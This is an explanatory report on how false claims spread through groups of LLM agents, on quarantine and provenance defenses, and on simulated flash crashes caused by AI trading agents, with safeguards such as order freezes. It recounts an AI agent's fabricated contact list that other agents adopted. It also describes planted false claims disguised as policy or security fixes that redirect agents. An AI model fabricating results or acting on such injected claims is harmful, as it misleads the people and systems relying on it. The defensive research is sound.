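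The false claim persisted in the agents' memories. AI Digest's project timeline, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, reproduces an organizer's message telling the agents that one of them had probably hallucinated some sign-ups, which they had all then recorded. Removing o3 at that point would have left copies in the other agents' memories. To prevent this, a quarantine has to catch the claim before other agents read it.

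*From Spark to Fire* models how a single false claim spreads through a group of agents and tests a quarantine that checks their messages claim by claim.

### When a false claim grows

The model follows one claim through rounds of messages and uses three quantities:

- **β** is the chance that an agent adopts the claim in a given round after reading a message from one agent that holds it.
- **δ** is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round.
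- **ρ(A)** measures how strongly loops in the network feed messages back to agents that have already sent them. A is a table of who reads whom, with a 1 for each link and a 0 elsewhere, and ρ(A) is the size of its largest eigenvalue. It is 0 in a network without loops, 1 for two agents that read each other, and 4 for five agents that all read one another.

If *s*ᵢ is the probability that agent *i* holds the claim, its probability in the next round is

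(1 − δ)*s*ᵢ + (1 − *s*ᵢ)[1 − ∏(1 − β*s*ⱼ)].

The part before the plus sign is the chance that the agent already held the claim and kept it. The rest is the chance that it did not hold the claim but adopted it from at least one of the agents *j* whose messages it reads. The product ∏ gives the chance that none of them passed it on.

At the start, hardly any agent holds the claim, so every *s* is close to zero and 1 − *s*ᵢ is close to 1. Two agents will rarely pass the claim to the same reader at once, so the expression in square brackets is close to β times the sum of the *s*ⱼ. The equation then simplifies to

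(1 − δ)*s*ᵢ + β∑*s*ⱼ.

Over repeated rounds in a network with loops, the number of affected agents changes by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ(A) per round. The claim spreads when this factor is above 1, that is, when **βρ(A) > δ**.

Suppose five agents all read one another, and one of them holds a false claim. After one round, each of the other four has adopted the claim with probability β = 0.37, and the original agent has dropped it with probability δ = 0.025. The expected number of agents holding the claim is then 1 − 0.025 + 0.37 × 4 = 2.455. The researchers fitted β and δ to their tests of such a network, in which 98% of agents held the claim after five rounds.

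Dividing βρ(A) by δ gives a reproduction number for claims that agents keep repeating. With a δ of 0.025, an agent holds the claim for 40 rounds on average, so the reproduction number is 1.48 × 40, or about 59. In a group of five agents, a number that high means the claim will reach everyone.

### What the condition misses

With these values, cutting links would stop the growth only if ρ(A) fell below 0.025 ÷ 0.37, or about 0.07. When each link is either present or absent, ρ(A) is at least 1 in any network with a loop and 0 in any network without one. Cutting links would therefore stop the growth only if it removed every loop.

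Even then, the claim can spread. The paper's appendix describes its chain as five agents, each reading only the one before it. Messages never return, so ρ(A) is 0 and the condition predicts no growth. Yet the claim reached 92% of the agents. The fitted β was 0.92, so even if each agent had only one chance to pass the claim on, the claim would reach the end of the chain about 72% of the time (0.92⁴).

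The condition fails here because it describes the long run. With the chain's fitted δ of 0.005, an agent would take about 138 rounds to reach a 50% chance of having dropped the claim. The test lasted five rounds, and most real jobs would also end long before agents dropped the claim.

The same thing happened in tests of LangChain and MetaGPT, two widely used programs for building groups of agents. In these tests, work passed strictly forward through four roles, ending with a reviewer. The researchers planted an outdated notice about a data source with the first agent. The reviewer did not reliably stop the notice, which spread to 89% of agents in LangChain and all of them in MetaGPT.

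The condition is also misleading when a defense is working. In a test with LangGraph, where a supervisor hands tasks to workers, the researchers' strictest defense cut β from 0.42 to 0.04 and the share of affected agents from 80% to 4%. But βρ(A) exceeded δ by 0.07, so the condition still predicted growth. Over five rounds, a small number of affected agents would grow about twelvefold without the defense (1.65⁵) but only by 40% with it (1.07⁵).

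The fitted values are uncertain. To measure β, the researchers planted a random codeword and counted how often agents repeated it, but repeating a codeword is different from believing a false claim. When they fitted the model to real attack messages, its predictions were typically off by about 17 percentage points. The close fit for the chain is also weak evidence, because the calculation started every agent at the average level observed after the first round instead of starting the claim with the first agent.

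### Cutting links or checking claims

Cutting links can still protect agents by leaving a false claim with no path to them, or by reducing how many agents read it at once. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) varied the number of links among six copies of the model grok-4.3. About a third of the agents that received a false claim adopted it, regardless of the number of links. When each agent had two links, the claim misled an average of 0.67 additional agents in the first round. That average rose to 1.33 with four links and 1.67 with five.

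In a chain, however, cutting a link also stops the work, because the next agent receives nothing. Checking claims lowers β and lets the rest of the message through. Checking also helps in networks without loops, where the growth condition is not useful.

Checking alone would have to be extremely accurate to meet the condition. In the five-agent example, β would have to fall from 0.37 to 0.00625, so the checks would have to stop about 98% of transmissions. If correction led agents to drop false claims half the time, raising δ to 0.5, the checks would only have to stop two-thirds of transmissions. Cutting links would also become more useful, because a single loop would no longer keep the claim growing.

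Checks are most valuable at agents whose output many other agents read. When the researchers planted an error in the LangGraph supervisor, it spread to every agent, but an error planted in a worker led to an infection rate of only 9.7%. In CrewAI, which also has a central manager, the rates were 100% and 15.9%.

### How the quarantine handles a message

The defense in *From Spark to Fire* is software that intercepts each message before the next agent reads it. It leaves the network's links unchanged and works in five steps:

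1. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, splits the message into separate claims.
2. A smaller language model compares each claim with a record of confirmed claims. It labels a claim green if it follows from the record, red if it contradicts the record, and yellow if it does neither.
3. The software deals with yellow claims according to its mode. *Speed* forwards them with a warning. *Balanced* verifies only those from influential agents, such as coordinators and summarizers. *Strict* verifies them all. To verify a claim, the software looks for evidence in a knowledge base and asks GPT-4o-mini to judge it. The claim may then turn green or red, or stay yellow.
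4. If any claim is red, the software holds back the whole message. It returns the message to the sender with the evidence and an instruction to rewrite it.
5. If the sender reaches a fixed limit on rewrites, the software removes any claims that are still red. It forwards those that are still yellow with a high-risk warning but does not add them to the record.

The final step, which the paper calls a circuit breaker, works more like a cap on retries. It stops the sender and the checker from going back and forth endlessly, but it doesn't cut the connection between agents.

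Suppose o3 had written, "The event is on 18 June. Tickets cost $10. Our 93 contacts are in the shared drive." If the record listed the event as free and on 18 June, the date would be green and the price red. The software would return the message, and o3 would have to correct the price. The contact list would be yellow because the record had no information about it. Speed would forward that claim with a warning, while Strict would look for evidence.

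To catch the error in the list, the verifier would have to open the file. If it looked only for a file with the right name, it might find the empty one that another agent had created and wrongly confirm the list.

### What it prevented and what it cost

The researchers planted one false claim in each task, such as a wrong source for a data set. The tasks covered data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge. Without a defense, a plainly stated claim rarely affected the final output. When the researchers presented the same kind of claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, it affected the final output in 77–100% of runs on five of the six programs tested and in 32–52% on the sixth, CrewAI.

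They then compared the three modes with three other defenses on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph. With reflection, each agent reviews its own message before sending it. AGrail checks whole messages and replaces unsafe ones with a placeholder. The control-flow guard blocks handoffs that break preset rules. They tested each defense in 1,080 runs, a third of which used the plainly stated claim.

| Defense | Infections prevented | Tasks completed safely | Tokens per safe completion | Seconds per safe completion |
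|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

"Infections prevented" is the share of runs whose final output was free of the planted claim. A task counts as safely completed only if the output was also usable.

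AGrail and the control-flow guard show why both measures matter, because they kept the planted claim out of most outputs but usually left no usable result. On AutoGen, when the claim appeared as company policy, AGrail prevented 89% of infections, but the system completed no tasks safely. A message often contains both a false claim and information the next agent needs, so blocking the whole message can stop the job. The new defense also holds back whole messages, but it tells the sender what to fix and eventually lets the rest of the message through.

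The token figures understate how many tokens the two guards use per usable result, because they cover only successful runs. If failed runs used as many tokens, AGrail would need about 180,000 for each usable result, compared with about 62,000 for Strict. The comparison may still be unfair to both guards, since the researchers adapted them to this test and may not have found their best settings.

Reflection performed worst against the more persuasive wordings, preventing at most 19% of infections. An agent that has accepted a false claim may fail to detect the error in its own message.

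More checking brought only modest gains. Strict used nearly three times as many tokens as Speed but prevented only 5 percentage points more infections. On LangGraph, all three modes prevented 77% of infections when the claim was presented as a security fix. On general-knowledge tasks, Speed did slightly better than Strict, at 93% against 89%.

To find out which parts of the defense mattered, the researchers removed them from Strict one at a time.

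| Version | Infections prevented | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting into claims | 40.0% | 11,663 |
| No screening or verification | 14.4% | 14,708 |
| Detection without blocking | 3.1% | 34,991 |
| No defense | 2.2% | 7,365 |

Detecting false claims without blocking them barely helped. Only 3.1% of runs stayed clean, compared with 2.2% with no defense, even though the software still analyzed the claims and used nearly five times as many tokens. The other results varied widely from run to run, so the exact ranking of the parts is less certain.

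This seems to conflict with the success of Speed, which forwards yellow claims with only a warning. Most of the planted claims probably contradicted something in the record, which would have led Speed to label them red and block them. Speed would probably do worse against a fabrication like o3's contact list, which might not contradict anything the agents had recorded.

### When the checker is wrong

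In a hand-labeled test, DeBERTa-v3-small, the small model that assigned the labels, was correct for 71% of claims, compared with 79% for GPT-4o-mini. The most dangerous mistake is a false green, which is a green label on a claim that does not follow from the evidence. DeBERTa-v3-small made this mistake on 2.3% of such claims, and GPT-4o-mini made it on 20.5%. The test probably had only about fifty claims, judging by the percentages, so these figures are rough estimates.

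A false green can do lasting damage because the claim enters the trusted record. Later messages that repeat the claim will also be green and any that contradict it will be red, so the quarantine would spread the error and block the correction. Better checkers should make this rarer. A larger version of DeBERTa gave no false greens in the same test, and current language models are much more capable than GPT-4o-mini. But if the checker and the agents use similar models, they may get the same facts wrong.

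The attacks were also simple. Each run had one planted claim, worded in advance, and the attacker did not adapt to the defense. A more determined attacker could get a harmless-looking claim into the record and build on it later, or send self-copying messages, which would give the checker many more chances to make a mistake.

Ordinary errors may behave differently from planted ones. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) followed errors that arose naturally as two or three agents revised answers one after another on topics such as DNA and the Roman Empire. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported content fell from 0.42 to 0.27. Later agents corrected or weakened 54.6% of the tracked claims and made 7.3% of them worse.

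The agents in that study could see the original question and probably knew a lot about the topics, so they had a good chance of noticing mistakes. Later agents have less to check against when a false claim is about a company's data source. Even in the study, the revisions lowered factual accuracy slightly, from 78.9% to 76.9%, and 15.2% of the changes deleted or overcorrected a claim. A quarantine that treats every uncertain claim as false could reduce accuracy in the same way.

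### Checking early

False claims become harder to recognize as agents build on them. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reports a company's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The next agent calculates an 8.3% rise from the wrong figure, and a third writes that the company "faced significant cost headwinds". A reviewer who sees only the finished text may find it consistent.

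Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong figures in financial reports that passed through four agents. Without any intervention, a program that compared numbers with the source material could detect 92% of the errors after the first agent but only 67% after the last.

They then tested checks at different points in the chain. With no checks, 60.7% of the errors survived to the final report. A single check at the end left 58.4%, while checks at every handoff left 16.2%. The check after the first agent caught 75.4% of the errors. The last check caught 10.7%, partly because few errors were left by then.

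The comparison exaggerates the benefit of checking early, because no agent remained to correct the errors that the final check flagged. The checks also had the correct figures to compare against, which real systems often lack. With them, only one of 266 interventions was a false trip.

*From Spark to Fire* also argues that late corrections are harder. Agents had produced an average of one round of contaminated work when the researchers intervened at the second step, and 3.9 rounds when the researchers intervened at the sixth. This shows that waiting leaves more work to repair, but not that agents become more resistant to correction.

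A warning can help even before a claim is checked. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave some members of three-agent groups a misleading passage. A one-sentence warning that the information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points when the group decided by vote. The warning did not significantly reduce accuracy when the information was true.

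### Recording where claims come from

Agents can attach a record of each claim's source and evidence to their messages. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed unsupported claims through five small language models, each summarizing the previous one's text. Only 31% of the claims still had their original meaning at the end without records, compared with 96% with records. When the same model filled all five positions, the figures were 63% and 97%.

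The records stopped agents from adding details to an unsupported claim, but the claim still arrived. Cao and Dou did not test whether an agent would refuse to act on a claim marked as unsupported. Detection without blocking failed, which suggests that a label alone may not be enough.

Records can also show when apparent agreement has a single source. After o3's claim had spread, four agents remembered the contact list, but their memories were not independent evidence. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing each of an agent's beliefs with its strength, its uncertainty, the evidence for it and the reliability of its source. Software would reject changes to beliefs that had too little evidence and give less weight to agreement among agents that had copied one another.

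In a test on deceptive content, a prototype reduced unsafe responses from 68% to 8% and blocked 1% of harmless cases. That is encouraging for individual decisions, but the test did not measure how false claims spread through a group of agents.

Records matter most after a quarantine fails. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) found that honest agents may keep passing on false evidence after the agent that introduced it has left. Agents that have already read a false claim need to be restored to a state saved before they adopted it. Returning the message to its sender, which *From Spark to Fire* calls rollback, does not help them.

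In the AI Village, that would have meant restoring the memories of all four agents, deleting the empty file and discarding the lists they had "rebuilt". It would also have erased any useful work since o3's first message. A record of which claims depended on which others could allow a narrower repair that removed the contact list and any plans based on it but kept the date and location of the event.

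Agents may also need the correct information to replace what the software removes. In about a third of the interventions in Singh and Pawar's tests, the next agent dropped the wrong figure but did not insert the right one, leaving a gap in the report.

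## Automatic halts for AI trading agents in a simulated market

A false claim can cause a crash even if no agent passes it on. If hundreds of AI agents trade the same stock and read the same fake headline, they may all sell within a few minutes. Quarantining messages cannot contain this correlated selling, so a control has to stop the trades themselves.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) checked whether published designs for trading agents can do that, and simulated a market to measure what happens when they cannot. AI agents already trade for individual investors. The US broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for AI agents by September 2026.

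### What the published designs leave out

The audit covered 15 designs from academic papers. In most of them, several copies of a language model play roles such as analyst or researcher and discuss whether to buy, sell or hold. Wang and Saxena looked for controls that would still work if the model decided badly. No paper described a way to stop trading without waiting for a model's answer. No paper described a design that both recorded where news came from and required a second source before acting on it.

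Waiting for the model to decide can take too long. TradingAgents, the most widely used design, needed more than 240 seconds per decision in its fastest configuration. It has a risk management team, but the team consists of language models that act by debating.

Seven of the designs have official code, but none of the seven programs enforces a position limit or a stop-loss order outside the model. In TradingAgents, the model writes a stop-loss price into its report, but no code acts on it. QuantAgent's code lacks both the risk agent and the stop-loss that its paper describes.

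The audit provides little evidence about commercial products. None of the seven programs can place an order, so a developer would have to connect them to a broker, and brokers have their own limits. A developer who copied one of these designs would still have to add the missing controls.

### How three models respond to news and falling prices

Wang and Saxena first measured how gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash trade. Each model managed 300 shares and faced each of 108 market situations three times. The situations combined nine recent price changes, from −6% to +6%, with three stocks and two positions, in which the shares were either just bought or already down 3%. Half of the situations also included an unsourced report that the company was under investigation over its accounts.

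| Model | Sold after the headline | Response to falling prices without a headline |
|---|---|---|
| Luna | 77% | Never traded |
| DeepSeek | 100% | Often sold if already losing money (89% of cases after a 6% fall) |
| Gemini | 100% | Bought in up to 67% of cases if the position was new; sold in up to 33% if it was losing money |

Nearly every sale after the headline was of the seller's entire position. A model that sells on news can start a crash, and one that sells on falling prices can deepen an existing crash.

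The researchers also replayed real hoaxes. All three models sold every time they saw a fake press release that cost Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes in 2000. Luna was more careful with a 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon. It held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, usually noting that the report needed confirmation.

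Gemini sold in 28% of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, but in 96% when it said "the President" instead. When Gemini didn't sell in response to the original wording, it usually identified the hoax. It had probably learned about the 2013 hack in training, so tests with famous hoaxes may overstate how well a model would handle a new one.

### How the simulated market sets prices

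The simulated market trades one stock for an hour, in steps of one second. The stock's true value is always $100. Each second, the price changes by

λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise.

λ is how much trading one share moves the price. It starts at $0.0004, so an agent that sells 300 shares lowers the price by $0.12. When the price becomes volatile, λ can rise fivefold, to $0.002. This increase models the scarcity of buyers during the 2010 flash crash.

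Value traders pull the price back by buying 80 shares a second for every dollar it falls below $100. If other traders steadily sell 200 shares a second, the price settles near $97.50, where value traders buy just as many (80 × 2.5).

Each AI agent starts with 300 shares and decides every 240 seconds, the delay measured for TradingAgents. The agents take their turns at different moments within that cycle. They buy or sell with the probabilities found in the first part of the study. Ten minutes into the hour, one of three shocks begins:

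| Shock | What happens | Fall without AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fake headline | The report of an investigation reaches about 14 in 15 agents | 0.1% |
| Sell program | Another trader sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes | 2.6% |
| Outside crash | Another trader sells 220,000 shares over five minutes | 9.2% |

Wang and Saxena count a fall of at least 5% below the true value as a flash crash. They ran most settings 50 times.

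### How agents start and deepen crashes

The fake headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200, and 100% with 300 or more. Results for the other two models were similar. With 400 agents, the price fell by an average of 9.6% at its lowest point.

Those 400 agents own 120,000 shares. The sell program sells the same number, but the price falls only 2.6%. The agents make the price fall further because they sell within four minutes, while the program takes ten. If 14 in 15 agents sell all their shares, about 467 shares reach the market each second, and value traders buy that many only when the price is $5.83 below its true value. The rest of the fall probably comes from several agents' orders arriving close together after λ has risen.

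The same calculation for 200 agents gives a fall of only $2.92, so their crashes depend on such clusters. When the researchers kept λ from rising, or made each agent split its sale into four smaller orders, 200 agents never caused a crash. With 400 agents, every run still crashed under either change, so the result for 400 is more robust.

Some models can cause a crash without any false news. The sell program became a flash crash in 94% of runs with 300 DeepSeek agents, which sold as their losses grew. In the outside crash, 400 DeepSeek agents increased the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%. Luna agents had no effect on either shock because they did not respond to prices alone.

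The outside crash deepened to 35.9% when the 400 DeepSeek agents made decisions faster, every 60 seconds, because they sold into the fall sooner and left value traders less time to buy. Speeding up the model therefore can't replace a halt that bypasses it.

### Comparing three controls with the exchange's pause

Wang and Saxena tested three controls that the published designs lack:

- **An order freeze** blocks all new orders from the agents for ten minutes after a sharp fall within one minute. The trip rule is a fall of more than three standard deviations of the usual one-minute change, which is only about 0.2% in this market.
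- **Hard limits** cap each agent at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position. The software uses the broker's prices, so false text in the model's input cannot change the result.
- **A second source** has to confirm a headline before an agent can act on it.

They also modeled Limit Up-Limit Down, the exchanges' five-minute pause for single stocks. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

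| Control | Fake headline | Sell program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Exchange's pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| *No AI agents* | *0.1%* | *2.6%* | *9.2%* |

The freeze helped against every shock because it responds to the price, whatever made the agents sell. Hard limits were slower to contain the headline crash because the agents began selling before any had lost money. Once the price had fallen about 3%, the limits stopped the agents that had not yet sold, but 6% of headline runs still became flash crashes.

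Requiring a second source prevented the headline crash entirely but had no effect when agents responded to prices. The check also has to work for nearly every agent. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, the headline caused a crash in 88% of runs, but no runs crashed if the freeze and hard limits were also on. A second outlet may have copied the first, just as several agents' memories of o3's contact list all came from o3. Checking only who published a report would probably have let through all four hoaxes, which came from a hacked news account, accounts with false verification and a press-release service.

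### Why the exchange's pause misses the fall

The exchange's pause never began in 300 runs of the headline crash with 200 or 400 agents. The rule that triggers it compares the price with the average over the previous five minutes, and the agents sell slowly enough that the average falls too.

Suppose the price is steady at $100 and then falls evenly to $92 over four minutes. The last five minutes include one minute at $100 and four that average $96, so the five-minute average is $96.80. The lower edge of the band is 5% below that, at $91.96. The stock has lost 8% without reaching the edge, so trading continues.

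In the outside crash, the price fell faster and trading paused about twice per run. The agents still deepened the fall to 12.9%, because their orders waited during each pause and reached the market afterwards. A pause also stops value traders from buying, whereas the order freeze stops only the agents, so the price can recover while they wait.

### Why a limit should halt an agent instead of selling

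Investors often use a stop-loss to limit their losses, but it adds to the selling when the price is already falling. When Wang and Saxena replaced the 3% loss limit with a stop-loss at the same level, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks.

Suppose 400 agents hold 300 shares each, with stop-losses ranging from $95 to $97. The price dips to $97, and the first 50 agents sell within the same second. Their 15,000 shares push the price down to about $91, which triggers the other 350 stop-losses. If the limit halted the first 50 agents, their shares would never reach the market.

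The order freeze could not prevent this because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. With both the freeze and the stop-loss orders in place, all 150 outside crashes ended in collapse. A control that acts outside the model can still start a cascade if many agents have the same one.

The simulation probably exaggerates the size of the collapse. Real investors set stop-losses at more varied levels, and a fall that fast might trigger an exchange pause. But the same feedback occurs in real markets, and CME's software paused futures trading in 2010 to interrupt it.

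Halting also carries a risk, because the investor still owns a stock that may keep falling. The researchers tested this by simulating true bad news that lowered the stock's value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6–11.1% below the new value, and their investors ended 4.2–5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares. With the freeze and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value, and in this test being unable to sell was less harmful than selling in a crowd.

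### False halts in calm markets

The agents' own trades can trip the freeze when nothing is wrong. One sale of 300 shares moves the price by 0.12%, so two in quick succession may be enough to trip it. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the freeze tripped 0.6 times per calm hour. Raising the threshold from three to five standard deviations reduced this to 0.2.

Gemini's agents trade more in calm markets, and 400 of them triggered the freeze 2.4 times an hour at the lower threshold and 1.5 times at the higher one. Each freeze lasts ten minutes, so the lower threshold would block trading for 24 minutes of every hour. The higher threshold reduces protection only slightly, since the freeze and hard limits together kept every shock at that threshold within 1.5 percentage points of its level without agents.

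The position limit also affects how much useful trading the agents do. With the freeze and a cap of 300 shares, Gemini's agents traded 4.1% of their holdings per calm hour, down from 9.8%. The cap equals the number of shares each agent starts with, so it blocked further purchases. With a cap of 600, they again traded 9.8%, and the hard limits protected the market almost as well.

A freeze that triggers easily may also be open to abuse. Someone could sell a few hundred shares to trigger it and keep the agents out of the market for ten minutes. A higher threshold would make that more expensive.

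### Changing the agents and the market

Wang and Saxena varied one setting at a time to find out what the crashes depend on. The table gives some of the results, which are for DeepSeek's policy except where agents used different models. In the main setting, the headline caused a crash in 92% of runs with 200 agents and in all runs with 400.

| Change | Headline crashes, 200 agents | Headline crashes, 400 agents | Outside crash, without agents → with 400 |
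|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent has its own cycle of 60–600 seconds | 0% | 13% | 9.2% → 13.3% |
| Agents use a mix of the three models | 92% | 100% | 9.2% → 12.8% |
| Agents follow five different investing styles | 4% | 100% | 9.2% → 14.1% |
| The headline reaches only half the agents | 0% | 100% | 9.2% → 17.3% |
| Value traders buy twice as much | 0% | 100% | 4.6% → 8.6% |

Giving agents different cycles helped most. It spreads out their orders, much as jitter spreads out retries. Real agents are unlikely to share a fixed cycle, so the main setting probably overstates the danger for a given number of agents. But different cycles only raise the number of agents needed to cause a crash. With 600 agents on different cycles, 97% of runs still crashed.

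Mixing models did little to reduce selling after the headline, because all three usually sold in response. It did make the outside crash milder, because a third of the agents used Luna. Giving agents different investing styles led some to hold their shares after the headline, but telling others to follow price trends made even Luna's agents deepen the outside crash, from 9.2% to 12.7%.

In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the agent accounts Robinhood reported, but they would all have to trade the same stock and make similar decisions to have the same effect.

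Across the 15 settings tested, the freeze and hard limits kept the average deepest fall within 1.1 percentage points of its level without agents. The researchers also replaced the fixed probabilities with live calls to Luna for ten minutes after the headline. With 200 agents, 9 of 10 runs crashed, the same number as with fixed probabilities, so using measured probabilities does not seem to explain the result.

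### How far a fixed true value can support real conclusions

In the simulation, any price below $100 is too low, and value traders know it. They never run out of money or have to judge whether bad news is true, so the price recovers once the agents stop selling. In a real crash, buyers may leave because they do not know what the stock is worth, so the fall could be deeper and last longer.

The fixed value also favors halts, because an agent that waits will always see the price recover. In a real market, selling on bad news helps the price reach its new level, and blocking those sales can delay the adjustment, as China's halts did in 2016. The test with true bad news only partly answers this objection, because the value fell just once and value traders immediately traded around the new one. If bad news emerged over several days, an investor whose agent stayed halted could lose more than one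 who sold early.

The measured decisions also came from prompts that did not mention a freeze, so the simulated agents never rushed to sell before one. Agents that knew what triggers a freeze might do so, producing a magnet effect. The low threshold would leave them little time to act, but they could learn to sell at the first small dip.

The explanations are more reliable than the numbers. A moving average will lag behind a steady four-minute fall whatever the stock is worth, and stop-losses add selling to any falling market. The finding that 400 agents are enough applies only to a thinly traded stock with the assumed buyers. Wang and Saxena suggest fitting a more detailed simulator to the orders for one real stock.

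A comparison with historical data would also help. Collodel (2025), in *Interpreting the Interpreter*, had 30 simulated traders forecast interest rates after each of 283 European Central Bank press conferences. Their disagreement had a correlation of about 0.5 with real market volatility, which suggests that such simulations capture part of how markets respond but miss much of it.

### Existing duties of brokers and trading firms

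Rules that predate AI agents already require some limits outside the model. In the United States, Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, applies to brokers that trade directly on exchanges or give customers access to them. According to SEC staff guidance, a broker must block orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit, and reject orders whose price or size suggests an error. The rule's text, reproduced by LegalFix, applies the price and size checks to single orders and to orders placed over a short period, and also covers orders that appear to be duplicates.

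This rule addresses failures like Knight Capital's in 2012, when a fault in the firm's software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million orders to the market within 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, and the SEC brought its first enforcement case under the rule.

But the rule might not stop a headline crash. Each agent in the simulation sells $30,000 of shares that its investor already owns. The order is a normal size, adds no debt and is not a duplicate. A broker could check all 400 orders separately and find nothing wrong, because the danger comes from their arriving together. Limits that are too loose would help even less. *Market Access Rule*, part of a 2026 report by FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, describes firms with unreasonable capital and credit limits, and others that relied on outside vendors' controls without understanding them.

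In the European Union, a regulation called RTS 6 requires firms that trade by algorithm to check orders before sending them and to have a kill function that can cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. According to Wang and Saxena, the published designs fall short of this standard for ordinary trading software. The comparison is a little unfair, since the rules apply to trading firms and not to research prototypes, but it shows that the missing controls are familiar.

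A kill function could contain a headline crash if it were triggered in time, but a person would have only a few minutes to notice the fall, find the cause and act. The order freeze does much the same thing automatically. EU law also covers more than the firm's own losses. Before the MiFID II trading law took effect, Markets Media reported that firms giving clients direct electronic access to a market would need controls against trading that could contribute to a disorderly market. That requirement is closer to the problem of many small, legitimate orders, although a broker sees only its own customers' share of them.

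### What regulators said in 2026

US regulators mostly applied existing rules to agents. FINRA warned in January that agents might act beyond their intended authority, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* created no new requirements and reminded firms that its rules apply whatever technology they use. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms supervising agents consider restricting what the agents can do, having humans oversee them, and recording their decisions.

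In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked SEC Chairman Paul Atkins about AI agents at retail brokers, as Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports. Their 13 questions covered correlated trading and herding, according to Wang and Saxena. EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) reports that the CFTC, which regulates futures, scheduled a public discussion for 28 October on whether and how its rules apply when agents trade for others.

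Breeden (2026), deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June, that agents responding alike to the same trigger could amplify volatility. Breeden said existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person approve every action was unlikely to be realistic. Seers, reporting for Reuters in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, described the speech as a possible move towards AI-specific rules.

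Breeden also asked whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a crash. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a control that stopped only the agents worked better than one that stopped everyone, because buyers could keep buying. To stop only the agents across a whole market, an exchange would have to know which orders came from them, or rely on every broker to install a freeze.

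The Bank repeated its concerns in November. Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, said agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The committee's assessment that month examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

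How soon this will matter is uncertain. Breeden said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Professional traders interviewed in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expected to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents. Individual investors' agents may pose the problem sooner, since they already have accounts.

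In *Project Logos* (2026), BIS, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are building an artificial market in which language models manage investment portfolios. The project aims to compare the models with traders that follow simple rules, find out what makes the models act alike, and test ways to change their behavior.

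## Firebreaks and isolation boundaries against self-spreading messages

Anyone making a firebreak has to decide in advance where to put the gaps. Physicists study how things spread using a model forest, which shows why the position of the gaps matters as well as their number.

### The model forest

The forest is a square grid in which each cell holds one tree or none. A spark lands on a random cell. If it hits a tree, the fire spreads between trees in cells that share a side. When trees grow at random and fill less than about 59% of the cells, they form separate clusters, and a fire burns only one of them. Above that density, one cluster stretches from edge to edge, so a single spark can start a fire that crosses the whole forest.

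In 1999, Carlson and Doyle studied what happens when someone chooses where the trees go. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains that the best arrangement is blocks of trees separated by narrow firebreaks. Suppose a 100-by-100 grid contains 100 nine-by-nine blocks of trees, with gaps one cell wide between them. The forest has 8,100 trees, a density of 81%, but a spark burns at most 81 of them. If the same number of trees were placed at random, a spark that hit one would usually burn almost all of them.

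A designer who knows where sparks usually land can limit fires better by putting more firebreaks there, as *Re-inventing Willis* describes. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, found that such designs withstand the hazards they were built for but are very sensitive to design flaws and unexpected events. If lightning rarely strikes the south of the forest, the blocks there may be large, and a campfire there could burn far more trees than lightning does in the north. A single tree growing in a gap can join two blocks, so one spark burns 163 trees instead of 81.

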